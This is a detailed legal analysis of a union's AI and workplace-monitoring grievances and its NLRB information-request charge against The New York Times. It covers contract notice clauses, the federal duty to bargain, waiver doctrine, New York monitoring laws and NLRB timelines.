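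The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on Politico's homepage. Capitol AI Report-Builder wrote 500-word reports for paying subscribers, citing journalists' work. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had launched both without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. No human edited either product's output, and both made factual errors.

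The ruling shows that an arbitrator will enforce a notice clause against an AI product already in use. But the reasoning that the union has quoted is about accuracy, which falls under the human oversight rule. It explains little about how the arbitrator decided that the tools affected journalists' duties enough to require notice, which is what would help most in predicting the Times case. The Politico tools also publicly did a version of the members' own work, whereas a dashboard that counts engineers' pull requests doesn't formally change their tasks, so the Times could argue that it has no material effect on their duties. The union could reply, as it might under the job description clause, that requiring a minimum number of pull requests changes the job.

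The arbitrator did not shut the tools down. NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports that the union and the company negotiated the remedy over the following months, and Politico agreed to close the report builder and not to revive Live Summaries. A union that wins a case about notice can end up with more than notice, because the employer has to negotiate with a ruling against it. How much the notice clause contributed is uncertain, since Politico had also broken the oversight rule. The case took fifteen months from the first grievances, in August 2024, to the ruling on November 26, 2025. At the same pace, the Tech Guild would get a decision in about August 2027.

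### The McClatchy grievances

Unions at McClatchy, a chain of about 30 newspapers, filed similar grievances in April 2026. The company had introduced a "content scaling agent," a tool built on Anthropic's Claude that turns a reporter's published story into summaries, video scripts and versions for particular audiences. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’* reports that unions at the Miami Herald, the Sacramento Bee and the Kansas City Star accused the company of breaking clauses that require advance notice of any "major technological change." CJR also names the unions at the Idaho Statesman and several newsrooms in Washington State. *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that such clauses normally require 30 days' notice. The Sacramento newsroom found out about the tool only when an editor asked a reporter to check an AI summary of the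 reporter's own story.

The argument at McClatchy will probably be about whether the tool was a "major" change. Executives called it "Grammarly on steroids," and its help page compares it to a word processor, which makes it sound like a small addition to what reporters already had. Yet Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, told staff that journalists who embraced it would win and defiant ones would fall behind. An employer that tells staff a program will be decisive for their careers will find it hard to convince an arbitrator that the change was minor. The Times could face the same difficulty. If management says DX is only a reporting program, the union can point to any disciplinary notice that relies on it.

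No ruling on the McClatchy grievances had become public by October. Some of the unions gained more by bargaining. In July, union members at the papers in Washington State and Idaho ratified a contract that bars the company from replacing staff with AI and from disciplining them for a chatbot's mistakes, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s post-layoff future* (2026). In September, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionized workers across 17 publications. The company has not said that AI caused the cuts, and a month's warning about a summarizing tool would hardly have prevented them. Notice gives a union time to object, but what it can achieve in that time depends on its other rights.

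### What triggers the duty

The ABC News contract is more explicit. It requires the company to give at least three weeks' notice before implementing a generative AI system that employees may have to use to prepare written news material or other covered work, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA East Members at ABC News Ratify New Contract* (2025). Columbia Journalism Review lists this notice separately from the company's duties to negotiate over AI's impact and to meet twice a year. A newer contract at CBS News 24/7, the network's streaming channel, includes the same three requirements, according to Writers Guild of America East's *WGA East Members at CBS News 24/7 Ratify Third Union Contract* (2026).

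Clear wording can also work against a union. Transdev, a public transport company, had to give its union's president new bulletins or memoranda about policies and procedures ten days before they took effect. When it created a new supervisor position without notice, the union filed a grievance and lost. Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2025) reports that the arbitrator, Richard Horn, held that a position is neither a policy nor a procedure.

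The table shows whether each clause, if it were in the Tech Guild's contract, would have required notice when managers began citing DX figures in discipline.

| Contract | What requires notice | How early | Would the new use of DX count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | New AI tools that materially affect duties or could lead to layoffs | 60 days | Doubtful, because DX was not new and a plain count is not AI |
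| McClatchy papers | A major technological change | Normally 30 days | Doubtful, because the technology stayed the same |
| ABC News | Generative AI that staff may have to use in their work | At least three weeks | No |
| Transdev | Bulletins and memoranda on new policies or procedures | 10 days | Perhaps, if managers received written instructions |

The oldest-sounding clause in the table fits the Tech Guild's complaint best. Media unions wrote their AI clauses mainly to cover tools that produce journalism, and a company can start using ordinary software against employees without introducing a new tool. Glean fits the AI clauses better than ordinary software does, but if staff had already been using it to search documents, the company could still say that it had introduced nothing new when a manager used it to prepare a disciplinary notice.

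### The federal duty to bargain

Even if the contract has no useful notice clause, federal law may have required the Times to tell the union first. The duty to bargain under section 8(a)(5) covers pay, hours and other working conditions. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the Supreme Court held that an employer violates this duty if it changes such conditions without bargaining, even if it acts in good faith. The employer has to tell the union before the decision is final, and early enough for real negotiation.

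The NLRB applied this duty to surveillance in *Colgate-Palmolive* (1997), after workers at a factory discovered hidden cameras, including one in a restroom. The board rejected the company's argument that it could install cameras without consulting anyone. It compared the cameras to drug tests and lie detectors, which employers also have to bargain over. All of these can get workers fired, and using them is not a basic business decision, such as what to manufacture, that the law leaves to management alone.

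In *Brewers and Maltsters v. NLRB* (2005), a federal appeals court upheld the same rule against Anheuser-Busch. The company had hidden cameras in a part of its St. Louis brewery where employees took breaks, and disciplined 16 of them for what the cameras recorded. An employer can bargain over hidden cameras without revealing where they are by negotiating the general conditions for using them, such as what kind of suspicion would justify it and who may watch the recordings.

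Managers can use DX, like the cameras, to identify and punish individual workers. But the Times did not hide DX, and it records finished work rather than people on their breaks. The company would probably say that managers have always judged engineers' output and that DX only measures it faster. *Rust Craft Broadcasting* (1976) gives this argument some support. In that case, the board allowed an employer to replace handwritten time records with a time clock without bargaining, because the rule about recording hours had stayed the same.

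The union would answer that the standard had changed. Before DX, a manager might have told an engineer that a project was late. Now, according to Harnett, a manager can say that the engineer's count is 25% below the industry's. If managers enforce the industry's count as a minimum, it is a production standard, and employers generally have to bargain over new production standards. Whether DX created a "de facto quota" could therefore matter more under federal law than whether it counts as surveillance.

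It could also determine what happens to people who have already received warnings. The appeals court sent the brewery case back to the board to reconsider the remedy, and in 2007 the board again refused to undo the discipline, because the employees had broken rules that existed before the cameras and the law bars the board from reinstating people dismissed for cause. An engineer whose manager used DX to confirm two missed deadlines would be in a similar position. An engineer warned only for falling below a newly applied benchmark would have a much better claim, because the benchmark itself would be the unlawful change.

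### Whether the union gave up the right to bargain

A union can give up its right to bargain over a subject by agreeing to a clause that leaves the subject to management. The board has changed its position more than once on how clear that clause must be.

In *MV Transportation* (2019), the National Labor Relations Board adopted a test called contract coverage. The board read the contract in the ordinary way, and if the employer's action fell within a clause that let it act alone, the employer did not have to bargain. In *Endurance Environmental Solutions* (2024), a case about cameras in a waste hauler's trucks, the board overruled that decision and returned to an older test. The employer must now show a "clear and unmistakable" waiver, meaning that the union knowingly gave up its right to bargain over the particular subject.

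Suppose the Times contract had a management rights clause that said "the Company may set standards of performance and determine how to evaluate employees." The company would have a strong case under the coverage test, because comparing an engineer with a benchmark is a way to evaluate performance. It would probably lose under the waiver test, because the clause does not mention monitoring software or individual output data and so does not show that the union gave up its right to bargain over them.

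*Endurance* is the later ruling, so it governs in late 2026 unless a newer board decision has displaced it. The precedent is not secure, because Republican appointees made up the majority in *MV Transportation*, Democratic appointees made up the majority in *Endurance*, and President Trump has appointed new members since. By custom, the board overturns a precedent only with three votes, so empty seats slow such reversals. If the Times lost before the board, it could also appeal to the federal appeals court in Washington, which has long applied the contract coverage test, the one more favorable to the Times, whatever the board does.

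### Why the charge leaves this out

In its charge, the Tech Guild does not accuse the Times of changing working conditions without bargaining. The union has not said why, but one possible reason is that the NLRB leaves some disputes to arbitration.

Under *Collyer Insulated Wire* (1971), the agency can put a charge on hold if the dispute depends on what a contract means and the employer is willing to arbitrate. It can also do this when a union has already filed a grievance over the same events. The arbitrator then decides the case, and the agency usually accepts the decision if the hearing was fair and the decision does not clearly conflict with the law. A charge about DX would have been an obvious candidate for a hold, because the union had filed grievances about the same conduct on the same day and the Times said it would answer them through the contract's process. The union might therefore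 have gained little by filing one.

Leaving the claim out, however, may keep the union from raising it later. A union normally has six months to file a charge after it learns of a violation. The Tech Guild knew about the use of DX against individuals by May 21, 2026, when the union filed the grievances, so the time for a new charge probably ran out by November 21. The union could still try to add the claim to its existing charge, if the agency considers the two closely related, or file over some later change. Otherwise, if the arbitrator finds that the contract required no notice, the union may have nowhere left to argue that federal law did.

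### New York's notice laws

Section 52-c of New York State's Civil Rights Law, in force since May 2022, applies to private employers that monitor employees' phone calls, email or internet use. They must tell new employees in writing when they hire them, get a signed or electronic acknowledgment, and post the notice where staff can see it. The law exempts systems that manage the volume of email or internet traffic for maintenance or security and do not target individuals.

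Glean's copying of employees' email comes closer to what this law covers than DX's count of merged pull requests. Engineers submit pull requests over the internet, so a lawyer could argue that DX monitors internet use, but the count records work rather than browsing or messages. An employer can comply without naming either program, because the law supplies general wording to the effect that any use of email, phones or the internet may be monitored at any time and by any lawful means. An engineer who signed such a form in 2023 would have received all the individual notice the law requires, even if managers started reading DX figures aloud three years later.

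The law requires the employer to notify only individual employees, not the union. It does not require the employer to consult anyone or explain how it will use the information. The state attorney general enforces the law, with penalties of up to $500 for a first violation, $1,000 for a second and $3,000 for each later one. The union has not publicly accused the Times of breaking it.

New York City's Local Law 144 also requires employers to give notice when they use certain automated tools to screen people for hiring or promotion. The law might matter if the Times used a computed score to decide who gets promoted, but it does not cover discipline.

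A newer state bill would not fill the gap. The NY FAIR News Act passed the legislature in June 2026 with the support of the NewsGuild of New York (2026). As of its November 17 entry, the guild's list of announcements had not reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had signed the bill. It may still be waiting, since New York governors often sign bills from the June session as late as December, but the list alone cannot confirm that. According to its sponsors, the bill would require news organizations to put clear disclaimers on published content that AI substantially or wholly generated. Software engineers might have to build those labels, but a labeling rule would not require the Times to tell them or their union how it measures their work.

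## Whether the Times had to answer the union's questions

Section 8(a)(5) of the National Labor Relations Act requires an employer to give a union relevant information that the union needs to bargain or to enforce a contract. The charge at the NLRB depends on this duty, which is separate from the duty to bargain over monitoring. The Tech Guild could therefore win on its unanswered questions even if the contract allowed everything that managers did with DX and Glean. But it could lose on some of them, because it asked about all of the company's AI, including uses that the company has only considered.

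### How the courts define the duty

In *NLRB v. Truitt Manufacturing Co.* (1956), the Supreme Court derived the duty to provide information from the statutory obligation to bargain in good faith. The statute itself does not mention information. Truitt told its union that a raise of ten cents an hour would put it out of business, then refused to show any figures. The Court held that a company making such a claim in good faith should be willing to support it, and that the NLRB could treat Truitt's refusal as evidence of bad faith. If management told the Tech Guild's AI committee that DX only measured teams, the union could ask for proof on similar grounds.

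In *NLRB v. Acme Industrial Co.* (1967), the Court applied the duty to grievances. Acme was moving machines out of its plant, and its contract gave employees certain rights if that happened. The union filed grievances and asked where the machines were going and why. Acme replied that it had not broken the contract. The Court sided with the NLRB, holding that the Board needed to find only that the information would probably be relevant and useful to the union. A union therefore does not have to prove a violation to get records that would show whether one occurred. The union may also drop a weak grievance after seeing them, before both sides pay for an arbitration.

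Under *Detroit Edison Co. v. NLRB* (1979), a union with a right to relevant information may not be entitled to all of it in the form it prefers. A power company gave employees an aptitude test for a better job, and when none scored high enough, it hired people from outside the bargaining unit. The union asked for the questions, the answer sheets and each person's score. The Supreme Court held that the company could withhold the test from the union, because a leak would spoil it for future use, and could require each employee's consent before revealing a score.

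The NLRB presumes that information about the pay and working conditions of a union's members is relevant. For other subjects, such as the company's products or its plans for other departments, the union has to show why the information matters to its work.

### A ruling about productivity software

The closest recent case, *Qwest Corporation*, also involved software that rated employees. The board's three members at the time, Prouty, Murphy and Mayer (2026), decided it in February 2026. Qwest, a telecommunications company, used a program called Link2Success to score the technicians who install phone and internet lines in Seattle, and it disciplined some of them for low scores. Their unions filed grievances and made three requests for information.

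- One union body asked for the supervisors' handbook to the program. The board ordered Qwest to hand over the part with the criteria for judging technicians, but not the rest.
- Another asked for documents showing how the scores allowed for the time it takes to park downtown. Qwest replied that it used a company average for each job and had no separate figure for parking. The board accepted this and dismissed the claim.
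- The same body asked about every failure of the dispatching app in July 2021. Qwest listed two dates, and a union officer remembered trouble on eight more. The board sent this claim back for a judge to decide whether a manager had ever told the union that no other records existed.

By the same reasoning, the Tech Guild should be able to get any written guidance on how managers should judge engineers by DX figures. But if the Times has no document showing how its benchmark allows for mentoring or code reviews, the NLRB will not make it create one. The technicians' unions also had an advantage because they asked about particular programs in connection with particular people's discipline, while the Tech Guild, at least by its own public description, asked about AI in general.

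### The parts of the request

The NewsGuild of New York describes a request with five parts. They differ in how well the union can justify them.

| What the union asked about | How it could use the answer | How easy it is to justify | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current use of AI | To check whether managers are keeping to the contract | Easy for monitoring, evaluation and discipline of members, harder for products | Too broad |
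| Past use | To date any change in what managers did | Fairly easy back to December 2024, when the contract took effect | Too broad, too much work |
| Planned use | To prepare for bargaining or a grievance over notice | Easy if the plan affects members' work | Trade secrets |
| Contemplated use | To object before the company decides | Hard | Speculative, or nothing in writing |
| Effects on employees and workflow | To tell whether working conditions have changed | Easy | No such analysis exists |

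The union needs to give some explanation of how even its question about current use relates to its members' jobs. A program that managers use to evaluate engineers is plainly part of the engineers' working conditions, but one that recommends recipes to readers isn't, though it could become relevant if it took over work that engineers do now. Tech Guild members build many of the paper's digital products, so the union could probably connect more of the company's AI to their jobs than most unions.

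It is harder to judge whether the Times had to answer questions about the future. If it had decided to give every team lead a dashboard of individual DX figures in September, that plan would have a clear effect on members. But if a director had only wondered aloud whether AI might one day write performance reviews, the Times would have little to disclose and the union would have little to bargain over.

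The Times Guild had a better reason to ask about such ideas, because it was negotiating a new contract and had made proposals on AI. The Tech Guild already had a contract with more than a year left. It could say that it needed the information to prepare for the AI committee, or to learn of changes in time to demand bargaining, but it would have to explain that need in more detail. Neither side has published the letters, so the reasons the union gave are unknown.

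### What the company could object to

By the union's account in Fox Business, the company objected that the Times Guild's questions about AI were too broad, speculative, burdensome or irrelevant. It may well repeat those objections, and some would have merit. But under long-standing board law, an employer cannot respond to a broad request with silence. It must provide the part that is clearly relevant and ask the union to narrow or explain the rest. An employer that objects to the work involved must show that the burden is real and be willing to discuss a less burdensome way to meet the union's need.

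The Times might also object that some of the information is confidential. It might not want to reveal an unreleased product, or its contracts with DX and Glean might forbid it to share prices and technical documents. Under *Detroit Edison*, it can ask for safeguards, such as blacking out parts of a document or having the union sign a confidentiality agreement. But a promise to a supplier does not by itself release the Times from its federal duty to provide information, and it has to raise confidentiality promptly. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law reported that the board had ruled against a Florida gaming company that refused to let a union view a video of an incident for which it had disciplined two employees. The company lost because it had raised confidentiality too late.

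The Times may be unable to get some information. If managers used one of DX's custom benchmarks, the union would want to know which companies were in it. The NLRB can expect an employer to ask a supplier for records the employer could reasonably get, but DX has promised never to disclose the companies' names. The Times could still say which benchmark it chose, who chose it, and whether managers knew what it measured.

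The company might also argue that the union has given up its right to the information. That defense succeeded in January 2026 in *WP Company LLC, d/b/a The Washington Post*, when Administrative Law Judge Rosas dismissed a complaint brought on behalf of another NewsGuild local. The union had asked for each employee's salary by name. The judge found the information presumptively relevant but ruled that the union had waived its right to it. Under a 1989 settlement that was still in force, the Post supplied salaries without names. In several later rounds of bargaining, the union proposed getting the names but each time signed a contract without them.

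The Tech Guild has no comparable history, since this is its first contract. The Times could argue that the two sides set up the AI committee to handle such questions. That argument would be weak under the waiver test, because the union did not clearly give up its right to request information about AI by gaining a right to discuss it twice a year. A clause about information requests elsewhere in the unpublished contract could matter more.

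### Refusal or delay

The union says the Times has refused to answer, and the company says it will answer "in due course." The difference matters less in law than in public, because an employer also violates section 8(a)(5) by delaying unreasonably. There is no fixed deadline, so the board considers how complex the information is, how hard it is to retrieve, and the employer's stated reasons for the delay.

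The union filed its charge 56 days after its first request. In *Woodland Clinic* (2000), the board found a delay of about seven weeks unlawful because the employer offered no evidence to justify it. Kaplan, Prouty and Wilcox (2025) relied on that case in *Pacific Bell Telephone Company* in ruling that the company had taken too long to answer questions about an employee's discipline. Pacific Bell had supplied the records in pieces over six months. Its reasons, which included extended vacations, did not explain the whole delay, and the records were not complex or hard to find.

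A later *Pacific Bell Telephone Company* decision (Murphy, Prouty and Mayer, 2026) found shorter delays of 42, 64 and 104 days unlawful, but it is weaker evidence because the board did not examine whether each delay was reasonable. Pacific Bell had agreed in a 2022 settlement that the allegations would count as admitted if it broke the settlement's terms, and the board held that it had broken them. In a separate opinion, Mayer pointed out that nobody had ever proved the alleged violations.

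Employers can justify some delay by communicating with the union. In *TDY Industries* (2020), the employer avoided a violation by raising its confidentiality concerns at once, asking the union to discuss what it needed, and promptly sending everything that was not sensitive. Kaplan and colleagues noted that Pacific Bell had done none of this.

The Times can fairly argue that a history of its AI use takes longer to compile than one employee's disciplinary file, and eight weeks may not be too long for that. The company would find it much harder to justify taking eight weeks to name the programs that managers use to evaluate engineers. If it sent nothing and gave no reasons in that time, the union would probably win on the simple parts of the request. If it wrote back to ask for more time or a narrower list, the case would be closer. The company says it has handled more than 80 other requests,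 but that would not help it much, because the board judges each request on its own facts.

The delay also kept growing after the union filed. If the Times had still sent nothing by early December 2026, the union would have waited more than eight months, longer than in the Pacific Bell case. Answering late would not necessarily end the case, since the board ruled against Pacific Bell almost two years after the company sent its last documents.

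The wording of any complaint could matter. In the Qwest case, Prouty and colleagues removed a finding that the company had delayed in providing the handbook, because the complaint had alleged only a failure to provide it. The NLRB docket for the Tech Guild's charge lists a refusal to furnish information. If the Times eventually answers in full, the NLRB's lawyers would need to allege delay as well.

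### From a charge to an order

The NLRB's regional offices, rather than the union, investigate charges and argue the cases. The general counsel, who is independent of the board members, supervises those offices. If a regional director dismisses a charge, the union can appeal to the general counsel, but it generally cannot take the claim to court itself.

In December 2025, the acting general counsel, William Cowen, changed the procedure for all charges filed after October 1 of that year in *New Agency Wide Docketing Protocol* (2025). The lawyers Moore and Thomas (2026) explain in *The NLRB's Backlog Leads to Change in Unfair Labor Practice Charge Process* that a union must now submit initial evidence or risk dismissal before any investigation. The Tech Guild could meet this requirement with its three letters and any replies. But Bloomberg Government's *Glitches in New NLRB Docketing System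 Lead to Case Dismissals* (2026) reports that regional offices have dismissed some charges over missed deadlines or questionnaires that asked for information unions had already sent.

Bureaucracy Times' *The NLRB Announced a Backlog Victory and Left Out the Dismissals* (2026) calculates from the NLRB's figures that dismissals made up 47% of closed charges in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, compared with 22–30% in each of the previous nine years. The figures do not separate weak charges from those that failed on a technicality. The NLRB (2026) dismissed an information charge against AT&T in California on July 14, only 50 days after a union filed it. The Tech Guild's charge could also have been dismissed after June 9, when the docket still listed it as open.

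If the regional director finds merit, the next step is usually an offer to settle, and many cases end there. The rest proceed to a complaint, then to a judge and possibly to the board. The table shows how many months after the charge some recent cases over information requests reached each stage.

| Employer | Complaint | Judge's decision | Board's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacific Bell (2023 charge) | 5 | 11 | 24 |
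| Qwest | 7 | 22 | 52 |
| San Francisco Chronicle | 8 | Not known | Not known |
| Washington Post | 31 | 39 | Not known |
| The New York Times (2024 charge) | None listed after 17 | Not reached | Not reached |

The wait is unpredictable, as the contrast between the Chronicle and the two newspapers at the bottom shows. According to the NLRB's *Hearst Communications Inc., d/b/a The San Francisco Chronicle* (2024), a charge alleging, among other things, a refusal to provide information reached the agency on October 9, 2024, and led to a complaint the following June. The union filed its earlier charge against the Times one day after the Chronicle charge, and the NLRB docket listed no action on it by March 2026. The docket does not identify the bargaining unit or the information at issue. If the dispute concerned the Tech Guild's first contract, any order would come too late to help, because those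 negotiations ended two months after the charge was filed.

These cases were delayed partly because the board in Washington had too few members to decide cases for most of 2025. It has since worked through many of them, and the regional offices have also reduced their backlog, though more slowly. Between January 7 and June 2, 2026, the regional offices processed 13,006 cases and received 12,491 new ones, according to the NLRB (2026).

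A change in the board's policy could add a further delay. The board has long refused to put information charges on hold for arbitration, so the Tech Guild's charge can go forward while its grievances are pending. In the 2025 Pacific Bell decision, Kaplan, then the chairman, wrote that he was open to reconsidering the policy. He has left the board, but Law360's *Confirmations To Labor Board Set Up Policy Shift* reports that the Senate has confirmed a third Republican member, which gives the Republicans the three votes that custom requires to overturn a precedent. If they changed the policy, the arbitrator might have to settle the information dispute first.

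An employer risks little by waiting to provide information, apart from bad publicity and lawyers' fees. The board does not fine employers for withholding it. The board ordered Qwest to provide the section of the handbook, post a notice about the violation for 60 days, and send a sworn statement that it had complied. If an employer ignores an order like this, the board has to ask a federal appeals court to enforce it, and the employer can face penalties for contempt only after the court does so.

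### How the answers could affect the grievances

Information about DX could help establish when managers began using it on individuals. The company might argue that the union filed its grievances too late or that the union had accepted the practice, and the date matters to both defenses. Written instructions to managers could show whether the benchmark was a minimum or only one factor to consider. Records of what the company told staff and union officers would be directly relevant to the claim about notice.

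The answers could also weaken the union's case. The Times's records might show that individual figures were visible to everyone from the first day, or that no manager ever asked Glean about an engineer. The union would then have reason to drop some of its claims, which is one of the purposes of disclosure the Supreme Court had in mind in *Acme*.

An NLRB order would probably come too late for the union to use the records in its grievances. If the board moved as fast as it did in Pacific Bell, it would rule on the Tech Guild's charge in May 2028, and if it moved as fast as it did in Qwest, it would rule in September 2030. An arbitrator who moved as fast as the one at Politico would decide the grievances in about August 2027. By the time the board ruled, the Times might also have deleted some of Glean's logs, unless it had kept them because of the dispute. The union has a better chance of getting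 the records in time if it asks the arbitrator, who can usually order or subpoena documents and can hold an unexplained refusal against the company.

The union could also send a narrower request now. It could ask for the guidance managers received on DX, the benchmark they used, the privacy settings and the dates of any changes to them, and any DX figures or Glean answers that contributed to a disciplinary notice. The Times would have less room to object that this request was too broad or speculative, and the request would cover DX's pull-request counts whether or not they qualify as AI. If the Times refused, the union could generally file a new charge over the refusal.
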